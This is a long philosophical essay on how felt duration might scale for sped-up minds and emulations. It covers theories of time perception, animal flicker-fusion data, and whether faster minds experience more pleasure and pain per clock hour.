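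Reports from accidents fit this well. Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti interviewed survivors of life-threatening danger. Of those who had believed they were about to die, 78 percent reported that time had passed differently, almost always more slowly, and 68 percent reported faster thoughts. One driver felt that his car took five minutes to stop, and added, "My mind speeded up."

*Slow time perception can be learned* (Buckley, 2014) lists four possible explanations of such reports: the senses might record more information, the brain might use more of it, the brain might process it faster, or memory might store it more densely. In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested whether frightened people see more. They dropped volunteers backwards from an amusement park tower into a net 31 metres below. The fall lasted 2.49 seconds.

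Each volunteer wore a wrist display that rapidly alternated a number with its negative image. When the images alternate too fast, they blend and nobody can read the number. The team first found each person's limit, which averaged 47 milliseconds per cycle during the day, and then shortened the cycle by 6 milliseconds. If the fall had slowed down vision as a slow-motion camera does, the volunteers should have been able to read the number.

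Seven of the jumpers also timed the fall with a stopwatch. After watching someone else jump, they imagined the fall, and their timings averaged 2.17 seconds. After their own jump, the average was 2.96 seconds, 36 percent longer than before and 19 percent longer than the real fall. If the temporal resolution of their vision had also risen by 36 percent, they should have read the numbers with 79 percent accuracy, but they did no better than people who stayed on the ground. Stetson and colleagues concluded that time had not slowed during the fall, and that richer memories made it seem longer afterwards.

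Phillips replies that this conclusion assumes that perceived duration depends on how finely the senses divide up time. On his account, thoughts can speed up while vision stays the same. The experiment is not evidence for or against his account, because the team did not measure how fast the volunteers were thinking. An older experiment that he cites is harder to explain by memory alone, because people judged the time as it passed. In 1961, Jonas Langer and colleagues asked people to estimate five seconds while being moved towards or away from a precipice. Those moving towards the edge thought that five seconds had passed after 3.37 seconds, and those moving away after 4.22. More recently, *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat* (2024) linked people's sense of how fast time was passing to their bodily arousal. Arousal could be speeding up thought, but it could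 also affect the sense of time directly.

If a pedestrian and the street around her are sped up equally, she has the same thoughts during a red light as she would at normal speed, and the wait feels like an ordinary minute. If only she is sped up, she has time for about a thousand times as many thoughts, and the wait feels enormously long. But an account based on the ratio of her thinking to outside events doesn't assign any length to the time she spends adding up numbers with her eyes shut, because she has nothing outside to compare her thinking with.

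Mogensen also objects that mental activity has no natural unit. Comparing how much thinking a person and a bee do in a minute may be like comparing the charge that flows through a wire with the water that flows through a pipe. This objection is much weaker for a sped-up copy of a human brain. The copy has the same kind of thoughts as the original, so it does a thousand times as much thinking in the same time, whatever the unit.

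### Counting frames

People seem to hear the last few notes of a melody as present all at once. Philosophers call the short stretch of time experienced this way the specious present. William James, whom Shanahan quotes, compared it to a saddle with "a certain breadth of its own". Carla Merino-Rajme proposed in 2014 that experience is a succession of separate frames, each filling one specious present and each felt as one unit of time. On her view, an event's felt duration is the number of frames it takes up.

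Merino-Rajme thinks that people form a rough impression of how many frames an experience contains. Mogensen considers that unnecessary, since someone whose frames sped up might instead notice details that are normally too quick to see, such as the turns of a fly in flight.

Some evidence suggests that vision works in frames. People looking at a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wagon wheels do in films, where the camera takes separate pictures. Michael Herzog, Leila Drissi-Daoudi and Adrien Doerig argued for frames in 2020, based on experiments they had published in *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (Drissi-Daoudi et al., 2019). In these experiments, a vertical line appears on a screen, followed every 40 milliseconds by a pair of lines, each pair further out than the last. Observers see two streams of lines moving apart. If the lower half of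 the first line is shifted slightly to one side, the whole stream seems to have the shift. If a later line has the opposite shift, the two shifts cancel.

With opposite shifts at 0 and 330 milliseconds, observers could not report either one, even when they tried. When the second shift came at 490 milliseconds, they could report it. In a test with three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, the first two still cancelled and the third stayed separate, although it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. A sliding window of 450 milliseconds should have combined the second and third shifts as well. The results make more sense if one window closes and another opens. Windows lasted up to 450 milliseconds for about half of the observers and at least 290 milliseconds for the others.

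Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, recorded brain activity from the scalps of 18 people during the same task. About 200 milliseconds after a shift, activity at the back of the head carried information about the shift, even when observers never saw it as a separate event. A different pattern, roughly 400 to 600 milliseconds after the lines first appeared, corresponded to what they consciously saw. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, found that other objects appearing on the screen did not end these windows early.

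According to *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration* (2023), a window's length depends on the number of milliseconds, not the number of lines shown. This result doesn't establish an absolute physical rate, because the experimenters changed only what people saw, while their brains ran at normal speed. In a brain running uniformly a thousand times faster, the processes that open and close a window would speed up with everything else, so a 450-millisecond window would last 0.45 milliseconds.

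Whether felt duration consists of a number of windows is much less certain. The first window opens when the lines appear, and Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues don't know when windows open in ordinary life. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, also suggest that the brain attaches duration to a percept as a label, much as it does colour, which seems to make counting windows unnecessary. A single percept could then present an event as long or short, whereas on Merino-Rajme's account everything within a frame takes up the same unit of felt time.

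Other researchers link frames to the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of about ten cycles a second, which would make a frame about 100 milliseconds long. Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020), in *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, tried to change this rhythm by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp. They taught 18 people to recognise a 600-millisecond interval, then showed them a grey circle for 300 to 900 milliseconds and asked whether it had lasted the same time. The current alternated at each person's own alpha frequency, which averaged 10.4 cycles a second, or two cycles a second slower or faster.

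If the rhythm followed the current, 600 milliseconds would contain about five cycles under the slow current, six under the middle one and seven under the fast one. Intervals seemed longer under faster currents, as a theory of frames predicts, but only the difference between the slowest and fastest currents was statistically reliable on its own. People's judgements did not become more precise.

A later experiment did not find the effect. Mokhtarinejad, Tavakoli and Ghaderi (2024), in *Exploring the correlation and causation between alpha oscillations and one-second time perception*, used similar currents and a sham condition with 24 people, who judged whether a disc appeared for exactly one second. None of the currents reliably changed their judgements. The two experiments don't flatly contradict each other, because these participants relied on their everyday idea of a second instead of an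 interval they had just been taught, but the case that alpha rhythms determine how long an experience feels rests on one modest effect.

If frames are the right measure, the red light lasts about 133 frames of 450 milliseconds for an ordinary pedestrian. In the fast street, the light and the pedestrian's frames are both a thousand times shorter, so the count is still 133. For a sped-up pedestrian in the ordinary street, it is about 133,000. Counting alpha cycles instead would multiply all these numbers by the same factor. Counting frames also gives a duration to thinking with one's eyes shut, if thought also comes in frames.

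A higher frame rate does not explain the result of the tower experiment, however, because it should have helped the volunteers read the display. Mogensen therefore allows that felt duration may be more than one thing. Faster thought would explain why accidents seem to last longer, and frame rate would explain differences in how finely creatures see, such as those in the animal flicker data.

### Available actions

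Simon Prosser's account, as Mogensen describes it, starts from the idea that people perceive things partly in terms of what they could do about them. They see a ball as catchable, for example, or a gap as crossable. On this account, time seems to slow down when people perceive more possibilities for action in a given interval.

Suppose the pedestrian passes the time by pacing. In the fast street her legs are a thousand times faster, so she can take as many steps as usual before the light changes, and the wait feels like a minute. In the ordinary street her brain is fast but her legs are ordinary. Each step takes as long as ever, and she gains only the fraction of a second that people usually need to react. If available actions determine felt duration, her wait should feel scarcely longer than a minute, even though she has most of a day's thoughts during it. Phillips's account implies that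 it should feel much longer.

Prosser could reduce the difference by counting shifts of attention as actions, since a fast brain can make many more of them. This would bring the account closer to Arstila's. Otherwise, the account implies that giving the same fast brain a tiny, quick body would make the wait feel far longer, even though its thoughts ran at the same pace.

### A length that belongs to the experience

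Lee mainly argues against the idea that a stretch of experience has a felt length of its own, as a road has a length in metres. Lee attributes this view, or something close to it, to Barry Dainton. On this view, the felt length is part of what the experience is like, whatever the subject later remembers, and it can differ from clock time.

How long a red light feels to a sped-up mind depends on what determines felt duration. Lee discusses a person whose neural processing doubles in speed just before an hour of pain, and grants that in some sense the hour would be subjectively just like two. If felt duration follows neural processing in this way, the wait feels like a minute in a street sped up to match the mind, and a thousand times longer in an ordinary street. But someone could also hold that felt duration follows clock time.

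A subject cannot feel how fast her experience is flowing. Suppose, to adapt an example of Lee's, that Quickly watches a two-hour film at normal speed and Slowly watches it at double speed. Their experiences could match moment for moment. Slowly's experience would run at twice the rate of Quickly's, but this rate is felt time divided by clock time, and she does not experience clock time.

One of Lee's objections starts from the oddball effect, in which a different image after a series of identical ones seems to last longer, even though it doesn't. On a view like Dainton's, the stream of experience would stretch at that point, so everything else in it should stretch too. But Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman found that an odd sound doesn't make a light flickering at the same time seem to flicker more slowly. A defender could say that hearing and sight stretch separately, but would then have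 to say how many separate streams there are. This difficulty casts doubt on the theory but doesn't change what it implies for a fast mind, because a uniform speedup would stretch all the streams together.

The other objection rests on Lee's view of how experience is structured. To perceive one sound as following another, the brain has to combine signals that arrive at different times into a single representation. Lee infers that hearing A before B is one experience that presents both, rather than an experience of A followed by an experience of B. On this view, the stream of consciousness is a series of such experiences, which Lee calls atoms. Each atom can present events as long or short, but nothing gives the series a felt length. Dainton, by contrast, thinks that an experience of a melody has the experiences of its notes as parts. Lee leaves the full defense of the atomic view to other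 papers, so readers who side with Dainton can reject the objection.

A defender might still identify felt length with the amount of information that passes through experience. Busy scenes do seem to last longer. *Time perception without clocks* reports that, across more than 4,000 ratings of how long videos lasted, people rated city scenes as longer than office scenes of the same length.

The flow of information is not the same thing as felt duration, though Lee accepts that the brain may use it to keep track of time, as someone might judge how long a dinner lasted by the number of courses. A creature could have rich experiences without any mechanism for tracking time, or could track time with a dedicated circuit that ignores how much it perceives. Hearing divides time more finely than sight, yet time does not seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Closing one's eyes cuts off a great deal of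 information but does not make time seem to rush by.

Lee also lists several things that "information" could mean, from how improbable a scene is to how many noticeable events it contains. The fast-minded pedestrian in the ordinary street sees a red lamp that doesn't change for a minute, so she perceives hardly any more events than an ordinary person does. Her wait would feel about as long as theirs if felt duration depended on the number of events, but much longer if it depended on the number of thoughts.

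### Impressions after the event

Lee concludes that a long experience has a felt length only in the sense that it leaves its subject with an impression of how long it was. The pedestrian remembers waiting about a minute in the fast street and most of a day in the ordinary one. On this view, there is no further fact about whether she experienced 60 milliseconds of waiting in the fast street or a minute of it.

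Lee admits that this has odd consequences. Every moment of a five-minute pain matches a moment of a fifteen-minute pain at the same constant intensity, so the two feel exactly alike apart from the impressions they leave. Those impressions can change in the minutes after the pain, and someone too disoriented to form one would have had a pain with no felt length. A drug that altered the impression would alter the felt length, though this would comfort few people during the pain. Lee accepts these results because introspection doesn't contradict them, but they make it hard to say how much worse a longer-feeling pain is.

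The table gives the length of the pedestrian's wait on each account, assuming that intrinsic felt length follows neural processing.

| What determines the length | Everything 1,000 times faster | Only her brain 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 60 milliseconds | One minute |
| Pace of thought | Like an ordinary minute | About 1,000 times longer |
| Number of frames | Like an ordinary minute | About 1,000 times longer |
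| Available actions | Like an ordinary minute | Little more than a minute with an ordinary body |
| Intrinsic felt length | Like an ordinary minute | About 1,000 times longer |
| Later impressions | Remembered as a minute | Remembered as most of a day |

### Counting seconds with a fever

A fever is a mild version of speeding up the brain while the outside world stays the same, because it warms the brain but not its surroundings. The physiologist Hudson Hoagland reported in 1933 that when his wife was ill, she counted out sixty seconds faster the higher her temperature was. John Wearden and Ian Penton-Voak reviewed experiments on body temperature and time perception in 1995 and found that people's subjective time generally ran faster when they were hotter than normal and slower when they were colder.

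How much a fever should speed up counting depends on which processes control the counting. Three degrees of fever would speed up a process with a Q10 of 2 by 23 percent and one with a Q10 of 3 by 39 percent. Someone counting seconds would reach sixty after 49 seconds with the first process and after 43 with the second.

These results concern judged duration, so a defender of clock time can accept them and say that feverish people misjudge an ordinary minute. They are a bigger problem for an account based on available actions, because a person in bed with a fever can do less in a minute than usual, yet the minute seems longer to her. Prosser could reply that the fever speeds up her counting without changing her felt time. The results don't rule this out, because the experimenters asked only for a count.

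## Flicker perception in animals as evidence about subjective speed

Flies are hard to swat, and one popular explanation is that an approaching hand looks slow to them. If that were literally true, evolution would already have produced minds that run faster than ours. The main evidence is critical flicker fusion frequency, the rate above which a flashing light looks steady. It is about 60 hertz (flashes per second) in people, but many birds and insects see flicker at much higher rates.

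### Measuring flicker fusion

*Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013) describes two methods of measuring flicker perception. In a behavioural test, an animal learns to respond to flicker. For example, researchers had chickens choose between a flickering window and a steady one, and rewarded the right choice with food. They repeated this at different flicker rates and brightnesses until the birds could no longer tell the windows apart. The other method, the electroretinogram, requires no training. An electrode records the retina's electrical response to a flashing light, and researchers look for the rate at which the response stops following the flashes.

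Electrical recordings from the eye often give higher values than behavioural tests, because the brain can blur the signal further after it leaves the eye. In rats, the change from separate flashes to steady light involves the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, according to *Rat superior colliculus encodes the transition between static and dynamic vision modes* (2024). The retina therefore sets an upper limit on what the animal can see. A behavioural test is closer to what it does see, though an animal may also fail such a test because it is distracted or badly trained.

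Healy and colleagues found that the method made a difference of only 0.5 Hz, with a standard error of 5 Hz. But they compared different species, some tested with one method and some with the other, so they could have missed a real difference within each species.

The flicker fusion threshold, the rate above which a flickering light looks steady, rises by roughly the same number of hertz each time the light becomes ten times brighter. Comparisons between species therefore use the highest value researchers have found for each.

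### Fast and slow eyes

Most of the values in the table come from data collected by Healy and colleagues. Mogensen gives the values for the insects and for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird. The snail's value comes from *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, a 2022 systematic review.

| Animal | Threshold in hertz | Compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Giant African snail | 0.57 | About a hundredth |
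| European eel | 14 | 0.23 |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 0.25 |
| Tokay gecko | 20 | 0.33 |
| Rainbow trout | 27 | 0.45 |
| Human | 60 | 1 |
| Goldfish | 67 | 1.1 |
| Dog | 80 | 1.3 |
| Pigeon | 100 | 1.7 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | 2 |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 | 2.4 |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200 to 350 | 3.3 to 5.8 |

The review also lists a beetle at 300 to 500 hertz, but that figure comes from the beetle's heat-sensing organ, not its eyes, and the team that measured it acknowledged it was inaccurate. The review found few measurements for amphibians, spiders and some aquatic groups, so the true range may be wider.

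Healy and colleagues expected small animals with fast metabolisms to have the highest thresholds. Fast vision costs energy, and it only pays if the animal can turn or dodge quickly enough to use what it sees. They tested this on 34 vertebrate species, from a fish weighing a fifth of a gram to a 354-kilogram leatherback turtle. Their best model is:

threshold = 118.6 − 0.2 · M + 13.2 · log₁₀(q) − 41.1 · D

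M is body mass in kilograms and q is the resting metabolic rate in watts per gram. D is 1 for animals active in dim light and 0 for the rest. Ten extra kilograms of body mass lower the threshold by 2 hertz, and a tenfold higher metabolic rate per gram raises it by 13 hertz. Being active in dim light lowers it by 41 hertz, a larger change than either of these.

The model accounts for 79 percent of the variation among the 34 species. It predicts 66 hertz for humans, close to the measured value, but its predictions for individual species can be far off. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016) used a model based on the same data to predict a threshold of 95 hertz for the pied flycatcher, but the measured threshold was 146. Red squirrels and golden-mantled ground squirrels both weigh about 215 grams, yet the red squirrel's threshold is 60 hertz and the ground squirrel's is 120. The red squirrel also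 has the faster metabolism, so the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026) describes a much larger comparison, published in February 2026, of 237 species. Flying animals had thresholds about twice as high as animals that do not fly, and predators that chase agile prey had faster vision than animals whose food stays still or moves slowly. Light again made a difference, and smaller, more manoeuvrable aquatic animals tended to see faster than other aquatic animals. The university presents this as evidence that animals experience time itself at different speeds, but the data concern how fast eyes work, and a conclusion about the experience of time needs a separate argument.

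Flicker thresholds also differ between people. Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, tested 88 volunteers aged 18 to 35, who looked down a dark tube at a flickering light. By the most precise of the three methods, thresholds averaged about 50 hertz and ranged from 34 to 61. When 49 of the volunteers returned for two more sessions, differences between people accounted for about 80 percent of the variation, so most of the spread reflects lasting traits. Nobody has suggested that the person at 61 hertz lives through an hour and 47 minutes for every hour of the person at 34, as would follow if flicker thresholds measured subjective speed.

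### From flicker to subjective time

The idea that experience comes in frames goes back to the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer in 1864. He called their pace "the basic standard by which we measure time in observing nature" (quoted in Mogensen). If so, an animal with more frames per second would experience more subjective time in an hour. More frames should also let an animal separate events that blur together for others, so flicker fusion looks like a way to estimate the frame rate.

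The philosopher Jason Schukraft worked out a more careful version of the argument for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that wanted to compare the welfare of different species. His *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* (2020) does not assume that experience comes in frames. Fast vision takes resources, so evolution should favour it only where an animal can act on the extra information. If acting on it takes conscious decisions, an animal with fast eyes and a slow mind would waste the extra information. The brain would have to speed up as well, and experience would probably speed up with it.

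This reasoning applies to some animals better than others. A ground squirrel that spots a predator would benefit from more time to decide, because it has to judge whether the predator has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow, and which of several alarm calls to give. Tsetse flies also have very fast vision, but their behaviour is probably much more rigid, so the same argument gives little reason to think that their experience is fast. Schukraft also sets aside animals that live in dim light or rely mainly on other senses, such as bats and rats.

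If subjective speed were exactly proportional to the flicker threshold, which is 60 hertz in humans, each animal's threshold in hertz would equal the number of human seconds it experiences in a minute. A pied flycatcher would experience 146 seconds, a leatherback turtle 15, a fly with a threshold of 350 hertz almost six minutes, and the snail about half a second.

Schukraft did not endorse these numbers. He put the probability that species differ in subjective speed at 0.71, and the probability that flicker thresholds roughly follow such differences, if they exist, at 0.55 for suitable animals. Together these imply a probability of 0.39 that both are true. He also warned that a threshold twice as high need not mean a mind twice as fast. In a companion report from July 2020, Rethink Priorities combined 13 measures, including reaction times and features of the nervous system, and estimated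 that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as people. It concluded that the whole range among animals is no more than a hundredfold, with humans roughly in the middle.

### Senses that disagree

Hearing is the most obvious problem for inferring subjective speed from flicker perception. People can hear a silent gap of two or three milliseconds in a burst of noise, but they see a light flickering at 60 hertz, with a cycle of about 17 milliseconds, as steady. If finer temporal resolution meant more subjective time, a minute of a radio play would seem several times as long as a minute of a silent film. As Lee pointed out, it doesn't.

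Schukraft gives some evidence on the other side: the shortest interval at which people can tell which of two events came first is about the same for hearing, sight and touch. Judgements of order may therefore depend on a process that all the senses share, and the speed of that process could have more to do with experience than the limits of a particular sense organ do. But the large comparisons between species measure flicker perception rather than judgements of order.

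A defender can also accept that each sense has its own temporal resolution. If one animal's entire nervous system ran twice as fast as another's, its hearing and vision would each have twice the resolution of the other's, even though the two senses still differed within each animal. Evidence for this would be an animal whose senses are all faster by a similar ratio. Songbirds have excellent resolution in both vision and hearing, and insects have faster vision and smell than crustaceans. Schukraft knew of no systematic study across many species, and without one, a high flicker threshold may only show that an animal has fast eyes.

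Spiders are an awkward case because their several pairs of eyes can have different flicker limits. *Photoreceptor physiology of two species of crab spiders* (2026) reports that in both species one pair stops following flicker just above 10 hertz, while another follows it up to about 19 or 20 hertz in one species and 25 in the other. If these limits set the pace of experience, a single spider would experience time at two speeds at once.

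The human threshold also falls in dim light. In Schukraft's example, someone tries to follow a fly around a bright room and then turns the lights down. The fly becomes harder to follow, but it does not seem to speed up, and its buzz keeps the same pitch. Schukraft concludes that the threshold at a given moment does not determine subjective speed, but he leaves open the possibility that the highest threshold an animal can reach in good light might correlate with subjective speed.

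That reply works less well for comparisons between species. The threshold is 41 hertz lower in animals active in the dark, and this is already a difference between maximum values. An eye that works in dim light has to collect light for longer before it can respond, which blurs rapid changes. The gecko's threshold of 20 hertz and the iguana's of 80 fit this explanation, and they are no reason to think that a gecko's night passes four times as fast as an iguana's day.

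The proposed frames are also much longer than the flicker intervals people can detect. The frames in the experiments by Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues lasted up to 450 milliseconds, and those that other researchers link to the alpha rhythm last about 100. A person who sees flicker at 50 hertz detects changes every 20 milliseconds, many times within a single frame. So the flicker threshold does not measure the frame rate, just as a camera's shutter speed does not determine how many pictures it takes per second.

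Some experiments do connect finer temporal resolution with time seeming longer. Schukraft cites one by Hagura and colleagues (2012), in which people prepared to reach rapidly. Just before they moved, images seemed to last longer, flicker seemed slower, and they detected more letters in a rapid series. But the volunteers who fell from a tower in the experiment by Stetson and colleagues felt that the fall took longer without seeing any faster. So temporal resolution and felt duration can change together over short periods but don't have to, and neither experiment compares species.

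### Quick reactions

An assassin fly's nervous system takes 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare an action, while a human light-sensitive cell takes 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling. The fly finishes its hunt in about a quarter of a second. This speed might suggest that the fly sees its prey moving slowly and chooses when to strike.

But much fast behaviour doesn't need such experience. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand back before they feel the pain, because the reflex runs through the spinal cord. Schukraft thinks that flies start a chase by following simple built-in rules, and that hummingbirds probably stabilise their flight without awareness. Fast eyes would help these animals even if their experience were as slow as ours, or if the fly had no experience at all.

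Body size also explains some of the difference in reaction speed. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times faster than the largest, partly because small muscles move faster and signals travel shorter distances. Some small flies startle in 5 milliseconds, whereas people take 30 to 50 milliseconds to blink at a puff of air. These reaction times don't measure how much thinking fits into a second.

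Fast movement does not require fast vision either. The tiger beetle runs too fast for its eyes to track its prey, so it has to stop repeatedly during a chase to find the prey again.

These cases don't rule out fast minds in animals that use what they see to make flexible choices. For such animals, a high flicker threshold is one of several pieces of evidence for a fast mind. In 2026, The Debrief reported a proposal that each species has its own "timescape", which depends on how its brain assembles, updates, remembers and interprets information, most of which a flicker test doesn't measure.

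### What animals can tell us about a thousandfold speedup

Animals with fast vision have changed some parts of their nervous systems and kept others at the usual speed, so a pied flycatcher is not equivalent to a person uniformly sped up by k = 2.4. Such a person would use 2.4 times as much energy per gram, if each event took the same energy as before. The flycatcher uses about 14 times as much as a person, by the figures that Healy and colleagues and *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* use. Its spikes also last about a millisecond, as human spikes do, whereas uniform rescaling would shorten them.

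An emulated person running at k = 1,000, with eyes sped up to match, would see flicker up to about 60,000 hertz in a world that had also sped up. The similarity proof implies this because the durations that decide whether flashes blur together would all be a thousand times shorter. In an ordinary room the threshold would be somewhat lower, because the room would look very dark to such fast eyes. The result would be the same whether felt duration follows the clock, the pace of thought or the number of frames. A flicker test could therefore confirm that an engineer had sped up the visual system, but not show how long an hour felt.

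Extrapolating from animals does not help either. The flycatcher's subjective speed would be about 2.4 times a human's if subjective speed were proportional to the flicker threshold, but only about 1.6 times if it grew with the threshold's square root, and no existing measurement could tell these possibilities apart. At a thousandfold speedup, the two rules would give factors of 1,000 and 32.

The animal data bear somewhat on the view that minds need particular physical rates. If leatherback turtles and pied flycatchers both have experiences, anyone who thinks that experience needs a fixed visual rate would have to allow for rates that differ almost tenfold. But all these animals have neurons that work over milliseconds, so the comparison is not evidence about whether a mind could survive spikes that last a microsecond.

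The case for extra subjective time in an emulation rests on thought as much as on vision. Phillips's account ties felt duration to the pace of thought. Mogensen points out that this account is poorly suited to explaining differences in flicker thresholds between species, because faster thought need not sharpen vision. It is therefore an open question whether a flycatcher thinks faster than a person, but this doubt does not carry over to the emulation, which would think faster than the original person by design.

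## Whether a faster mind has more pleasure and pain per hour

Suppose an emulated person running at k = 1,000 has a headache that lasts an hour by the clock. In that hour her brain goes through as much activity as an ordinary brain does in almost 42 days. If her headache is as bad as 42 days of an ordinary one, a doctor with one painkiller should give it to her rather than to a human whose headache also lasts an hour. If it is only as bad as an hour of an ordinary one, she and the human have equal claims to the painkiller.

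Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. Where the length of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They distinguish this duration from the subject's impression of time, which a stimulant can distort while the brain's basic computations probably run at their usual speed. They ask whether an emulated person's four-year prison sentence should be measured in clock time or subjective time. At k = 1,000, four years by the clock would be 4,000 subjective years, and four subjective years would take a day and a half. They state the principle without arguing for it.

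Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, rely on the claim that a faster mind has more pleasure and pain per hour to argue that digital minds could get far more well-being than people can from the same resources. They expect such minds to think at least thousands of times faster than we do. Up to a point, doubling a mind's speed takes about twice as much hardware, so a digital mind could keep buying subjective years of life at a nearly constant price. The extra years could go to minds that already exist, so the argument should also persuade people who see no value in creating new minds.

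Lee gives an example that makes the principle seem like common sense. You must go through one of two sessions of pain, each an hour long by the clock and equally intense throughout, and your brain's processing will double in speed just before one of them. Lee thinks most people would choose the session at normal speed, because the fast hour would be like two ordinary hours of the same pain. But Lee also denies that a stretch of experience has a felt length of its own, and concedes that this preference may therefore have no basis. Almost every theory of well-being gives some weight to amounts of pleasure and pain, so the problem would extend beyond this choice.

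The two ways of measuring an experience can be written as:

By clock time: ∫ E(t) dt

By subjective time: ∫ E(t) · T′(t) dt

E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at time t, and T′(t) is the rate at which subjective time passes, which is 1 for an ordinary brain and k for a uniformly sped-up one. The second formula comes from *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics that defends subjective time. The table applies both formulas to a pain of constant intensity. The unit is one hour of that pain for an ordinary person.

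| | By clock time | By subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary hour of pain | 1 | 1 |
| The same pain run 1,000 times faster, in 3.6 seconds | 0.001 | 1 |
| The same pain run 1,000 times slower, over 42 days | 1,000 | 1 |
| A clock hour of pain in a mind running 1,000 times faster | 1 | 1,000 |

Clock time here means time on a clock that travels with the subject. According to relativity, observers moving at different velocities may disagree about how long someone's pain lasted, but as Mogensen points out, they all agree on what the sufferer's own clock would show.

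### Replaying Simone's life

Mogensen rejects the principle and challenges the thought experiment that many people find most convincing. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, down to the molecules, from her birth to her death. People then use the recordings to simulate her life on a computer, and we assume for the sake of argument that the simulation has her experiences. Some runs take decades and others less than an hour. Every run feels the same from the inside, so it seems they must all contain the same amount of good and bad experience. If so, clock time cannot be the right measure, and felt time is the natural replacement.

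He is willing to grant the last step, but he sees no good reason to believe that the runs are equally good.

One reason people give is that Simone could not tell the runs apart. Mogensen thinks this is less clear than it sounds. Someone in the sixth minute of a pain may be unable to tell her situation from that of a person whose pain has just begun but who falsely remembers five minutes of it. The first person's pain is still worse, and she could easily have told the difference during the first five minutes. So we have to compare two experiences from start to finish, which means deciding which moment of one to match with which moment of the other.

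Suppose Simone's 80-year life is run once at ordinary speed and once in an hour. If we compare the runs at equal clock times, they are easy to tell apart, because after half an hour she is 40 in the fast run and a newborn in the other. The runs match perfectly at equal subjective times, but comparing them that way already assumes that subjective time is the right way to line them up.

A defender could try to avoid the choice by saying that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is any way of pairing off their moments so that the subject couldn't tell the members of a pair apart. Mogensen answers with a mind that comes into existence, feels a constant pain for one second, and vanishes. It remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds. He compares this with the same mind feeling the same pain for two seconds. Pair each moment t of the short pain with this moment of the long one:

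f(t) = 2t

The moment at 0.3 seconds in the shorter pain corresponds to the moment at 0.6 seconds in the longer one, and so on. As with Lee's pains of five and fifteen minutes, each moment feels the same as its partner, so by the proposed definition the two pains are indistinguishable. But the two-second pain is surely worse, because it is the same pain for twice as long.

The example counts against the general claim that indistinguishable experiences are equally good or bad. It is also a problem for functionalists who want to extend their premise about unnoticeable differences from the character of an experience to its amount. But if the brain behind the constant pain runs at its usual speed, about twice as many spikes occur in two seconds as in one, whereas every replay of Simone's life contains exactly the same events. A defender can say that the two-second pain is worse because more happens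 in it, and that nothing more happens in a slow replay. This reply is reasonable, but it now depends on what happens in the machine rather than on what Simone could tell.

### The same steps at any speed

The other reason for thinking the runs equal is that they all carry out the same computation. In the forum discussion that Tomasik started, Pablo Stafforini argued in 2012 that running a program faster doesn't change the amount of pain in it, but only fits that pain into less time. Tomasik agreed, and added that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally however quickly a computer runs them.

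Mogensen thinks it is a mistake to draw conclusions about experience from what a model omits, such as durations in the case of Turing machines. Experience takes time, so he presumes that a model of the basis of experience is incomplete if it leaves out time.

Readers of Mogensen's informal summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, raised another difficulty. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the waits between steps but doesn't slow the signals inside it. If the subject feels nothing during the waits, a slow replay contains no more pain than a fast one, even measured in clock time. In a note to his paper, Mogensen allows that one might reject the assumption that the replays fill different amounts of time with experience.

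For a digital computer, then, both measures might agree about Simone. They would still disagree about emulators like the Heidelberg chips, whose voltages change continuously. Anyone who resolves the disagreement this way must also say what a single step of a computation feels like, which was already a problem for the functionalist account of pauses.

### Two brains, one of them twice as fast

Mogensen notes in the 2023 version of his paper that one could make a similar argument for equality using biological brains instead of computers. Suppose two identical brains go through the same physical events, except that in one, signals travel twice as fast and each neuron waits half as long between spikes. A pain that lasts ten minutes in the slow brain lasts five in the fast one. Many people would call the two pains equally bad, including people who think minds require living tissue.

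He replies that this argument has the same fault as the one about computation. It starts from a description of a mind as a series of states, which leaves out how long the states last, and ends with the conclusion that how long they last is irrelevant. He argues that anyone who thinks the two pains are equally bad needs a different reason, though he doesn't claim to have shown that they differ in badness.

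The reply is good against someone who infers from a timeless model that the two pains are equal, but weaker against someone who knows that one takes five minutes and the other ten and still judges them equal. The only fact a timeless model is supposed to leave out is that experience unfolds in time, and the fast brain's experience also unfolds in time.

Suppose the membrane time constant is 20 milliseconds in a slow brain and 10 milliseconds in a fast one. A pain that lasts 10 minutes in the slow brain lasts 5 minutes in the fast brain, but it lasts 30,000 time constants in both. Defenders of clock time think the badness of a pain depends on its length in seconds, while defenders of subjective time think it depends on a quantity without units, such as the number of time constants.

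### Why would a longer-feeling pain be worse?

To make his positive case against the principle, Mogensen takes each theory of felt duration and asks whether whatever supposedly makes time seem longer would also make a pain worse.

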